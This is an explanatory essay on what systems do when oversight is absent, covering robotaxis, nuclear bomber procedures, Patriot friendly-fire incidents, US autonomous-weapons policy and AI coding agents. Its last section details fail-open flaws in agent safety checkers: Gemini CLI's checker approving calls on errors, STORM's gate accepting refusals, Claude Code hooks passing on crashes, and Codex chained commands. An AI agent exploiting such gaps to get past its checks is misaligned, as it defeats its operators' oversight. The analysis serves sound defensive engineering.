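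When the system approaches its limits or detects a fault, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over, and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and slows the car to a stop in its lane, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². A system approved for lane changes may be able to reach the hard shoulder. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

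At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and another 160 metres while braking at 4 m/s². The system therefore has to control the car for more than half a kilometre after requesting help. It may not be able to do this in a severe failure, so the regulation allows the system to start the manoeuvre immediately.

The regulation also requires the system to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as eye movement or use of the controls, have shown otherwise within the past 30 seconds. A driver who shows no such signs gets a warning and then a transition demand. Assuming that the driver is unavailable is the safer default when a system depends on a human to take over.

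Because each car has its own driver, a thousand simultaneous requests for help do not form a queue. The drawback is that somebody has to sit in every car and stay awake. A robotaxi company saves that labour by sharing remote workers among many cars, so it needs a fallback that works when all the workers are busy.

The UN has also drafted broader rules that cover vehicles without a driver. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and monitor their vehicles once they are on the road. The forum responsible for UN vehicle rules scheduled a vote for June 2026. New UN regulations normally come into force about six months after countries receive formal notice, so one adopted then could not apply before early 2027.

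### What regulators have done since

The California DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local officials can declare an emergency zone electronically, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles. Digital Policy Alert lists the emergency provisions as in force from July 1.

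The 30-second rule addresses the 53-minute call. The two-minute rule is more limited, because a car may be unable to follow the instruction it is sent. Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. Several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes despite a planned exclusion zone, and some reportedly ran out of battery power. Some removals took three or four hours because tow trucks could not get through the congestion, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to make companies prove through testing that their cars can handle such events.

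The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has done less about power cuts. San Francisco had asked it to make disaster planning an early priority and to require plans that companies test with local agencies and update as their fleets grow. The CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* of September 4, 2026 instead covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles.

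San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's request to expand, citing the San Francisco power cut as evidence that the cars could block buses and trolleys. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), CPUC staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on public roads and that the objection was outside the scope of their review. They did ask Waymo how it protected riders during major disruptions, and approved the expansion on August 14 after receiving its answer. Dividing responsibility makes it easy for each agency to leave the problem to the other.

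State legislators have added their own requirements in Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies will need local technicians who can go to a stalled car, and they will have to notify local governments of system-wide failures. Most of these requirements start in July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

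The law also allows penalties when a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). That may cover a case like the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late, but it would not cover a car that blocked a fire engine for 20 minutes, which is long enough for a fire to spread.

Federal regulators have so far relied on a warning. In a letter to developers on July 8, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and told the companies to make fixing it a priority.

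The DMV took stronger action on November 17, when it ordered Waymo to stop driving on California freeways. The order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, also reports that the DMV considered the cars an imminent hazard. The order covered only freeways, where the DMV saw the danger, so Waymo could continue its service on city streets.

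A day later, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because several cars could not get through flooded streets and had caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo acted earlier for the next storms, announcing with Lurie on November 23 that it would pause rides in the Bay Area ahead of bad weather forecast for Thanksgiving, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). If the storm is mild, an early pause cancels some rides unnecessarily, but it lets the cars return to their depots while the roads are clear and the remote staff have time to help. A company cannot pause service ahead of an earthquake or a substation fire, so its cars still need a way to clear the road when nobody answers their requests for help.

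## Firing rules for weapons when orders or identification are missing

A weapon that fires without waiting for orders or identification can kill the wrong people, but one that waits too long may let an enemy missile through. Military planners therefore have to decide in advance what should happen when headquarters sends no order or an aircraft does not respond to a radar identification request. In the late 1950s, US bomber crews had instructions to turn back if they heard nothing. In Iraq in 2003, a US air defence crew took a British Tornado's failure to respond as one more sign that it was an enemy missile, and shot it down.

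### Bombers that turned back

By the late 1950s, the US Strategic Air Command feared that Soviet missiles could destroy its bombers on the ground with only minutes of warning. It wanted the bombers in the air as soon as a warning came, but the warning might be false. It therefore adopted a procedure first called "fail safe" and later "positive control". The bombers took off and flew towards their targets as far as a set point outside Soviet territory, then turned back unless they had received a valid coded order to attack.

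The opposite rule would have been to attack unless recalled. If 300 bombers take off and 5% of them lose radio contact, 15 bombers miss any later order. Under positive control, those bombers don't attack, so a real attack is slightly weaker. Under the opposite rule, they miss the recall after a false alarm and fly on to their targets with nuclear weapons. Positive control made it much less dangerous to launch bombers on a doubtful warning, so commanders could launch them early.

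The procedure works for a bomber because the aircraft can return to base if it turns back with enough fuel. A ballistic missile cannot turn back, so the order has to come before launch.

Positive control also depended on the crews' obedience, because in the late 1950s the bombs had no electronic lock that needed a code from outside the aircraft. President Kennedy ordered such locks in June 1962 for US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, and the Air Force later fitted them to its bombers' weapons. A crew that has not received the code cannot detonate a locked weapon even if it wants to.

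### Retaliation after command is lost

If an enemy destroyed everyone able to send the attack order, every bomber would turn back. The United States dealt with this risk mainly by adding more ways to send the order, so silence could still mean "do not attack". From February 1961 to July 1990, Strategic Air Command always had a command aircraft in the air, with a general on board who could take over if the ground headquarters was destroyed.

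Declassified documents show that President Eisenhower also authorised some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. These commanders had more authority when they could not reach the president, but one of them still had to decide to use the weapons.

British prime ministers write secret letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who open them only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government. Officials destroy the letters unread when a prime minister leaves office. People familiar with the system say the choices include retaliating, not retaliating and leaving the decision to the commander. After a long silence from London, a commander therefore turns to the letter, which may contain an order not to retaliate.

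The Soviet Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, left the launch decision to people, according to Valery Yarynich, a former officer in the Soviet rocket forces. In his account, leaders had to activate it in a crisis, sensors had to detect nuclear explosions, and communication with the high command had to be lost. Officers in a protected bunker then decided whether to launch rockets that would broadcast the attack order. Other former officials have described a more automatic system, and the design is still secret, so it is uncertain how much Perimeter left to people.

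If Yarynich is right, lost communications alone were never enough to permit firing. This matters because a power failure can cut off a headquarters' communications without shaking the ground as a nuclear explosion would.

### What a missing reply proves

Air defence crews use identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, which send a coded radio signal and wait for the correct reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder. In 2003, US and British aircraft used an encrypted version, which made the reply hard for an enemy to imitate.

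An identification friend or foe (IFF) check can return "friend" or "unknown", but never "enemy", because a valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, while a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot air defence system's performance in Iraq. Its 2005 report counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles. The board found that identification friend or foe (IFF) performed poorly, a problem it had already seen in training exercises. If transponders had failed to answer on a hypothetical 1% of friendly flights, 410 friendly flights and nine missiles would have been silent, so a contact that did not answer would have had only about a 2% chance of being hostile.

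Patriot also classifies a contact by how it moves. If one in ten of the silent friendly flights fits the software's description of a missile at some point, there are 41 false matches for nine real missiles, so a match has an 18% chance of being hostile. If only one in 1,000 fits, that chance is about 96%. When shooting down a friendly aircraft is roughly as bad as letting a missile through, firing makes sense only if the chance that a match is hostile is above 50%. Whether a missing reply justifies firing therefore depends heavily on how well the software separates missiles from aircraft.

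### The British Tornado

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station where the crew watch symbols on a screen. In one mode a person has to approve each launch. In automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it.

Early on March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The contact now met all the criteria for an attack, so they fired in self-defence.

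The inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado's transponder had answered any query during the mission. It considered a power supply fault the most likely explanation, and the crew may have had no warning of it.

The Patriot crew also lacked information that could have explained the missing IFF response. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The inquiry thought that, with this picture, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

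The software's criteria were also too broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq. Aircraft usually launch these missiles, and the Iraqi air force did not fly during the war, so nearly every contact that met the criteria was likely to be friendly. The crew could not have been sure of this a few days into the war, but the people who set the criteria could have allowed for it.

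The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it. But waiting would have been hard to justify to a crew who believed a missile was about to hit them.

Having a person make the final decision didn't help here, because the crew had no independent information to check the software's label. They couldn't tell from the missing reply that the label was wrong, since a real missile would not have replied either. Only a valid reply could have corrected it, and the Tornado's equipment could not send one.

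### The US Navy F/A-18

On April 2, 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command investigated and concluded that the Patriot system had misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi ballistic missile.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the first US policy for autonomous weapons, gives a more detailed account in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado was lost, Patriot batteries kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until somebody readied them. When a ballistic missile appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers readied in preparation. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

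Scharre also suggests that there was no incoming missile, and that interference between Patriot radars may have created a false track. The Patriot missiles fired at that track may then have homed in on White's aircraft. In Central Command's version, by contrast, the software misidentified a real aircraft. If Scharre is right, better IFF equipment might not have prevented the launch, because the system was reacting to a false track.

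The standby rule protected against an accidental launch only while everyone understood what came after standby. The officer meant the order to leave the crew a further decision, but in automatic mode the crew had none left to make.

The Defense Science Board recommended better IFF, better sharing of information between units, and more control for Patriot operators. It considered Patriot's largely automatic operation suited to heavy missile attacks, which Patriot did not face in Iraq. Dozens of batteries watched 41,000 flights and observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare mistakes could kill people. Between the two shootings, a Patriot radar targeted a US F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt.

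### What US policy requires

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version dates from 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. If operators can watch the weapon and stop an attack, it is "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Patriot in automatic mode is close to the supervised kind, while a homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous.

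The directive requires all these weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the phrase refers to broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

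Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not define an "appropriate" level or specify who decides it. The US government has defended this flexibility because weapons and situations differ. That is a fair reason to avoid one rule for both a ship's missile defences and a drone over a city. But unless someone writes down what each weapon's operators need to know, a crew with one minute and no air picture could meet the requirement as easily as a crew with good information.

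The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. If the radio link is jammed at that point, the weapon cannot get that input, so it must end the attack. The time limit is somewhat like the countdown for a rocket without tracking data, except that it runs whether or not the link is working.

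Under this rule, a weapon that loses its link may continue an attack if it is still within its limits. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. But it adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The Pentagon therefore accepts that holding fire also has drawbacks.

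Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this requirement if they target equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement in urgent cases.

### How the 2012 and 2023 texts differ

The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), has much the same structure. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, compared the texts and notes that the phrase about human judgment did not change. Human Rights Watch noticed that "shall" had become "will", which may sound less binding. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change only followed the department's style guide.

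| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot stay within them | End the attack or seek operator input | End the attack or obtain operator input |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select new targets | No equivalent clause |
| Supervised defence without senior review | May not select people as targets | May select only equipment as targets |
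| What such weapons may defend | Bases and platforms with people on them | Also remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels |

The limit on area is an important addition. A drone that flies at 150 km/h for 40 minutes can travel 100 km in any direction, so a time limit alone lets it search anywhere in a circle of about 31,000 square kilometres. An operator who intends to attack one airfield might want to restrict it to 100 square kilometres.

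The 2023 text omits the 2012 clause on lost communications, but this loosens the rules less than it appears to. The 2012 clause set a condition for skipping senior review, so a weapon that chose its own targets after losing its link needed approval but was not banned. The 2023 text also normally requires that approval for a weapon with any mode in which it is intended to work autonomously.

The older clause still had the advantage of specifying how a weapon must behave when its link fails, whereas the newer definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do. A designer could write a fallback that handles lost communications badly without intending to build an autonomous weapon. The general rules on testing and failures should catch this mistake, but a specific rule gives testers something definite to check. I think the Pentagon should restore the older clause.

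Neither version would clearly have protected the aircraft lost in 2003. An aircraft counts as equipment even when there are people inside.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until September 3 to produce it and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what a new version would say about lost communications. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days and explain it, but the notice may not be public.

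The memorandum requires the update to support faster adoption of AI while respecting the chain of command. AI systems must be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition does not require a person to approve each use of force. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. Commanders would therefore hold the power to stop a weapon, and its supplier could not use a remote switch to enforce its own rules.

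Michael Horowitz, who previously oversaw this area of policy at the Pentagon, thought updating the directive was sensible and already expected. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), he stresses that the update's value depends on its substance and on whether officials respect outside checks. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid revision could shorten testing or reduce the role of human judgement. He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

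A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a record of failures and near misses and prohibit using AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

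Manual control is a useful fallback for a weapon with a person beside it. Manual control of a distant drone needs a radio link, which may be what has failed. A law that relies on manual control should also specify what the weapon does when nobody can reach it.

### The new targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and, in a report carried by NDTV, described a new chapter on the future. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of war and rivals' progress may also require "completely autonomous systems".

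If the rule changed from requiring human approval to allowing a human veto, an attack would go ahead unless somebody objected in time. If an operator can properly examine one target every 30 seconds and the software proposes ten a minute, eight of the ten would go ahead without a proper check.

The doctrine also warns forces against relying too much on AI without human oversight, acknowledges serious moral and legal problems, and keeps commanders responsible for what happens. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That describes current practice, but the directive does not require this practice for every weapon, and the doctrine's chapter concerns what may come later.

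Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as one. Otherwise, a semi-autonomous missile could pass every test while its operator accepted targets from software that nobody had reviewed under the directive. This is a good argument for extending the rules to software whose recommendations people rarely have time to question.

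### Should a person approve every strike?

Some campaigners and governments want binding rules that keep people in control of decisions to use force. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. Anthropic, an AI company that supplied the Pentagon, argued that its technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The company refused to drop a contractual limit on using its technology in such weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

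Requiring a person's approval before a weapon fires has practical as well as moral advantages. The weapon does not fire if its link is jammed or its operator is overwhelmed. When it does fire, someone can be asked why they thought the target was lawful.

The main military objection to requiring approval at the moment of attack is that an enemy can defeat the weapon with a jammer. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where communications are degraded or denied and traditional systems might not work. If jamming breaks the link on 80 of every 100 drone flights, only 20 drones can strike under such a rule. The US government has also argued that automated targeting can be more accurate and so reduce the danger to civilians.

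Weapons already work around lost operator links in different ways. Many drones in Ukraine use AI to guide themselves over the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). At 100 km/h, that takes 18 seconds. If an operator has already chosen the target, the drone is carrying out a human decision. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says Russia's V2U can reportedly find, select and attack targets without any operator control.

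Jamming is a good argument for weapons that can keep to a target a person approved before the link failed. It is a much weaker argument for weapons that select new targets, because it supports them only if attacking something nobody has chosen is better than losing the drone.

Earlier approval can become outdated. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 km/h, each could be anywhere within 10 km of where it was seen, an area of more than 300 square kilometres that may also contain other vehicles. It is unclear whether the original approval covers a search for individual tanks, or whether the commander would be responsible if the swarm hit something else.

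A sensible rule for a weapon that has lost its communications link would let it attack only if it still recognises the approved target within the approved area and time. Otherwise it should break off and, if it can, disarm itself. This rule would waste some weapons, and an enemy could exploit it by scattering while jamming the link, so commanders would have to plan for missed targets.

The opposite default, in which a drone starts choosing its own targets when its link fails, is also open to abuse. Anyone with a jammer can then remove human control from the drone, perhaps near a town or a friendly unit. Senator Gallego's office asked whether the Pentagon had assessed attempts to cause such incidents and so turn allies against US bases on their territory.

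Missile defence is the hardest case for a strict approval rule. If 20 missiles will arrive within a minute, one operator has three seconds for each, too little for a real decision. An automatic mode that people can stop is reasonable there, because failing to fire may kill the people the system protects. But crews should use it only when such an attack is likely, and the software should treat an aircraft that does not answer an identification query as unknown. The Patriot crews in 2003 were using a system built to counter mass attacks, but many of the aircraft overhead were friendly.

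Countries have not agreed on rules for these weapons. At talks in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted to adopt binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The talks require unanimity, so the countries gave themselves two more years to draft proposals, which may be binding or voluntary. The Pentagon is expanding its use of these weapons. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous systems across the US military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

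## What AI agent software does when a safety check gives no answer

An AI agent can delete files, send email or change a company's software without anyone typing the command, so most agent programs check an action before carrying it out. The check may be a written rule, a second language model or a question to the user, and any of these can fail to produce an answer. Programs differ in what they do next, and parts of the same program may do opposite things. In Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, a rule that requires the user's approval blocks the action if no user is present. An optional checker in the same program approved the action if the model it relied on did not respond.

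### How a command gets from the model to the computer

The language model inside an agent cannot run anything itself. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model returns either text for the user or a tool call, which names a tool and the values to use with it. In a coding agent, the call may request a particular command. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the output to the model's input for the next step. The program can therefore stop any call before running it. In runtime assurance terms, the model is the complex controller, the check is the monitor, and the fallback is usually to do nothing.

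The simplest checks are fixed rules in ordinary code. Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three benchmarks for agents with narrow jobs, such as airline customer service. Nearly all of the enforceable requirements needed only a simple check. For example, an airline agent must not cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken. The benchmark put this rule only in the model's instructions, which the model might not follow, although a few lines of code could have compared the dates.

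A coding agent can run almost any command, so nobody can write a rule for each one. Developers therefore sometimes use a second model to judge commands that no rule covers. Google's consumer assistant applies fast rules first, then a model-based check, and then asks the user to confirm high-impact actions, according to *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*. A second model's verdict is text that usually arrives over a network, so it can be late or unreadable.

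All four kinds of missing information occur in AI agent software. An answer is absent if the request to the judging model times out, and invalid if the reply is neither yes nor no. An answer is stale if the user approved a tool for all future sessions months ago and has forgotten doing so. The check never runs if somebody switched it off or saved its rule in a folder that the program does not read.

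### A study of 496 model calls

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examines how 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, handle replies from language models. Weng and colleagues found 496 places where the programs call a language model and act on the reply. For each place, they asked which conditions should hold before the call, in the request and after the reply. They call these conditions a contract.

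A missing check is hard to find because it leaves no trace in the code, and people who read the code first tend to accept its omissions. The study therefore divided the work among four AI agents. The first read the code and described what each call was for, but not how the program did it. The second saw only that description and listed the conditions the call needed. The third saw only the code and listed the conditions the program enforced, and the fourth compared the two lists. Three of the researchers reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgements in all. They could not see the code when they reviewed the descriptions and the lists of needed conditions.

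At 82% of the call sites, the programs checked something both before and after the call. But only 5.3% of the sites met their whole expected contract, and the median site met a third of it. Programs commonly checked whether a reply had the right format but not whether its content was acceptable, such as whether the model had chosen an available tool.

The 5.3% figure makes the programs look worse than they are, because one unmet condition is enough to fail a site, and the average site had five or six. If a program had a 90% chance of meeting each of five conditions, independently of the others, it would meet all five at only 59% of its sites. A better measure is the share of individual conditions that the programs did not fully meet, which was 63%. They partly met most of these, for example on the program's main path but not on a less common one.

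Fail-open handling appeared 146 times, in 30 of the 40 systems. It accounted for 57 of the 130 cases in which the code allowed exactly what the expected contract forbade. One reason may be that developers concentrate on keeping the program running. The study found 479 conditions that handled errors and retries, but only 114 that limited replies to a list or range of permitted values.

Weng and colleagues use "fail-open" more broadly than runtime assurance engineers do, to cover any invalid reply that the program replaces with a default instead of rejecting. One of their examples is JARVIS, which asks a model whether a task needs a tool and makes no tool call unless the reply contains "yes". That default may spoil the answer, but it prevents an action. Including such defaults may help explain why the researchers found only one case out of 146 in which enforcing the missing condition would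 have narrowed a route to actual harm. They also left out code that runs only in a non-default configuration, which would exclude an optional safety checker however badly it failed.

People rarely get a chance to catch these mistakes. Of the model outputs that could determine a program's next step, 73% went only to the program or to other models, so no user saw them before they took effect.

### Gemini CLI's optional policy checker

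One of the failures the study traces through the code is in Gemini CLI's optional checker. The checker sends a proposed tool call and a security policy to a model, which must answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the tool has no policy, the checker sends an empty one, so there is no rule for the call to violate.

Five of the code's six return paths allowed the call. The checker returned "allow" if the model's reply was empty, if the program could not parse it, or if the request failed. It could block a call only if the program could parse the reply.

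Gemini CLI's optional checker returned an ordinary "allow" for each of these failures. Two later guards were built to fail closed, blocking the call if a checker reported an error, but they could not distinguish this "allow" from a real approval. Similarly, on the Cambrian railway lines, the signallers' screen showed speed limits as active after the software had stopped sending them.

The fix is a small change to the checker, which could return an error or a fourth value meaning "no answer" and leave the decision to the guards designed to make it. Adding a third guard would not help, because it would receive the same false approval.

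The damage was probably limited because few people are likely to use the checker. A copy of the program's documentation hosted by Mintlify lists a context-aware security checker, apparently the same one, as off by default. But the people who turn it on are presumably those who most want protection, and it would have given them none while the judging model was down. If long or unusual commands also cause more errors, the checker will fail more often on the calls that most need checking.

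Google may have changed the code since Weng and colleagues examined it. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) does not name this checker in any entry from mid-August to version 0.64.0 on October 14. A fix in version 0.58.0 involved "safety checkers" in the rules for writing files, but the one-line entry does not identify them. Version 0.59.0 made a related protection fail closed. This protection restricts the agent in project folders the user has not marked as trusted.

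### STORM's topic gate

The study's other example is STORM, a research program that writes long Wikipedia-style articles. Before it starts, it uses a model to judge whether the user's topic is appropriate. The model should answer "Yes." or "No." and give a numbered reason for a refusal. The code checks only whether the reply begins with "No", with a capital N.

| What comes back from the model | What STORM does |
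|---|---|
| "Yes." | Approves the topic |
| "No." with a reason | Rejects the topic |
| "no" in lower case | Approves the topic |
| A refusal to discuss the topic | Approves the topic |
| Nothing, because the request caused an error | Rejects the topic |

STORM fails closed if the safety check request fails. The programmers evidently planned for this, because they wrote code to reject the topic and apologise to the user. An unclear reply does not cause an error, so that code does not run and STORM fails open and accepts the topic.

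A refusal is also evidence that the topic is inappropriate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 10,000 topics are inappropriate, and that the model refuses to discuss 20 of those and 10 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A refused topic then has a 67% chance of being inappropriate, compared with 1% for topics in general. STORM's rule approves all 30 refused topics.

A safer gate would approve a topic only if the reply was exactly "Yes." This rule follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base access on permission. The gate would sometimes reject a harmless topic because the model had written "Yes, that's fine", but the programmers could loosen the test once users complained. The study examined only one version of STORM, so STORM's developers may have corrected the gate since.

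### Written rules in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI's ordinary permission rules are more cautious than its optional checker. Google's documentation, *Policy engine*, describes rules that each apply to a tool and either allow the call, deny it or ask the user. The program applies the matching rule with the highest priority. By default, it lets the agent read files and asks the user before the agent writes a file or runs a shell command.

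If nobody is present, as in an automated overnight job, the program treats "ask the user" as "deny". This is the right default for a coding agent, since a stopped job can usually run again in the morning. It also pressures operators to approve tools in advance. They can approve tools one at a time or use "yolo" mode, which approves every tool. Google advises extreme caution with this mode, and a separate setting disables it.

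The documentation does not give a general decision for a call that no rule matches. Users can supply one with a rule that covers every tool and asks for approval, but they have to be careful with its priority. The program calculates

final priority = tier + (priority in the file ÷ 1,000)

where built-in rules have tier 1, users' rules tier 4 and administrators' rules tier 5. A user's catch-all rule with priority 0 scores 4.000, while the built-in rule that lets the agent read files cannot score more than 1.999. The catch-all would therefore make the program ask before every file it reads, unless the user also wrote a higher-priority rule to allow reading. A user who gets tired of the questions may approve everything.

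The agent can keep running after losing some of its rules. On Linux and macOS, the main folder for administrators' rules must belong to the root account, and other users must not be able to change it. If the folder doesn't meet both conditions, the program ignores the rules in it. Google has a good reason for this, because anybody who could edit the folder could otherwise give themselves permission to do anything. But the program also drops the administrator's prohibitions, and less strict rules may then apply. The Cambrian trains faced the same risk when the signalling computer lost its temporary speed limits. The program would be safer if it ignored only the permissions in a suspect folder and kept enforcing the prohibitions, or if it refused to start until somebody repaired the folder.

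Google also warns that rules in a project's own folder currently have no effect, and that an underscore in the name of an outside tool server can make security rules fail silently. In both cases, an administrator could write a prohibition, see no error and assume it worked. The only reliable check is to try a forbidden action where it can do no harm and confirm that the program blocks it.

Since version 0.41.0, in May 2026, Gemini CLI has enforced its restrictions on untrusted folders even when no person is present, according to Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026). Fewer people now benefit from this change, because Google announced in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* that from June 18 the program would no longer serve free users or subscribers to its AI Pro and Ultra plans.

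### Claude Code and Codex

Other coding agents also treat a check that malfunctions differently from one that rejects an action. In Anthropic's Claude Code, operators can add a "hook", a script that examines each tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, the script blocks the call by exiting with code 2, while any other error code lets the call continue. A script that crashes usually exits with code 1, so a typing mistake in a safety check can disable it. Operators can guard against this by wrapping the script in another one that converts every error code to 2.

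Prompts to the user can fail open too. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (May 2026) reported that the prompt to trust a project defaulted to "yes" in four coding agents, and that Claude Code showed no such prompt when it ran unattended on a build server.

OpenAI's Codex had a different problem, which its developers fixed in December 2025. Users can join several commands in one line, and Codex compared each with its list of rules. If a rule allowed the first command and no rule covered the second, Codex ignored the missing result and approved the whole line, even if the second command would delete every file in the folder. Codex now runs a fallback check on any command that no rule covers, so the deletion would need approval.

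### "Fail" and "Ignore" in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across large groups of computers, makes this choice more explicit for operators. Before it accepts a change, such as starting a new program, it can send the request to an outside checking service called an admission webhook. The service may, for example, require every program to come from an approved supplier. Each webhook has a setting called `failurePolicy`. If the service returns an error or does not answer in time, Kubernetes rejects the request under "Fail" and continues without that check under "Ignore".

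The setting applies only when there is no valid answer. If the service denies a request, Kubernetes rejects it regardless of the setting. Keeping "denied" separate from "no answer" would have prevented the mistake in Gemini CLI's checker. The operator also chooses how long Kubernetes waits for an answer, from 1 to 30 seconds, with a default of 10.

Kubernetes defaulted to "Ignore" in an early test version of this feature and now defaults to "Fail". The setting applies only to the request types that the operator lists for the webhook. Other requests go through without the check under either policy.

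"Fail" can prevent the checking service from restarting. Suppose the service runs on the same group of computers that it protects, and every copy of it crashes. Kubernetes tries to start new copies, but they need approval from the service, which is not running. Nothing new can start until a person changes the configuration. Operators normally avoid this by exempting the part of the system where the checking service runs, which leaves a small area unchecked.

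### Why operators choose to fail open

A checker that fails rarely can still interrupt a large share of an agent's work, because agents make so many calls. Suppose a task takes 200 tool calls and the checker fails on 0.1% of them at random. The chance that at least one check fails during the task is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

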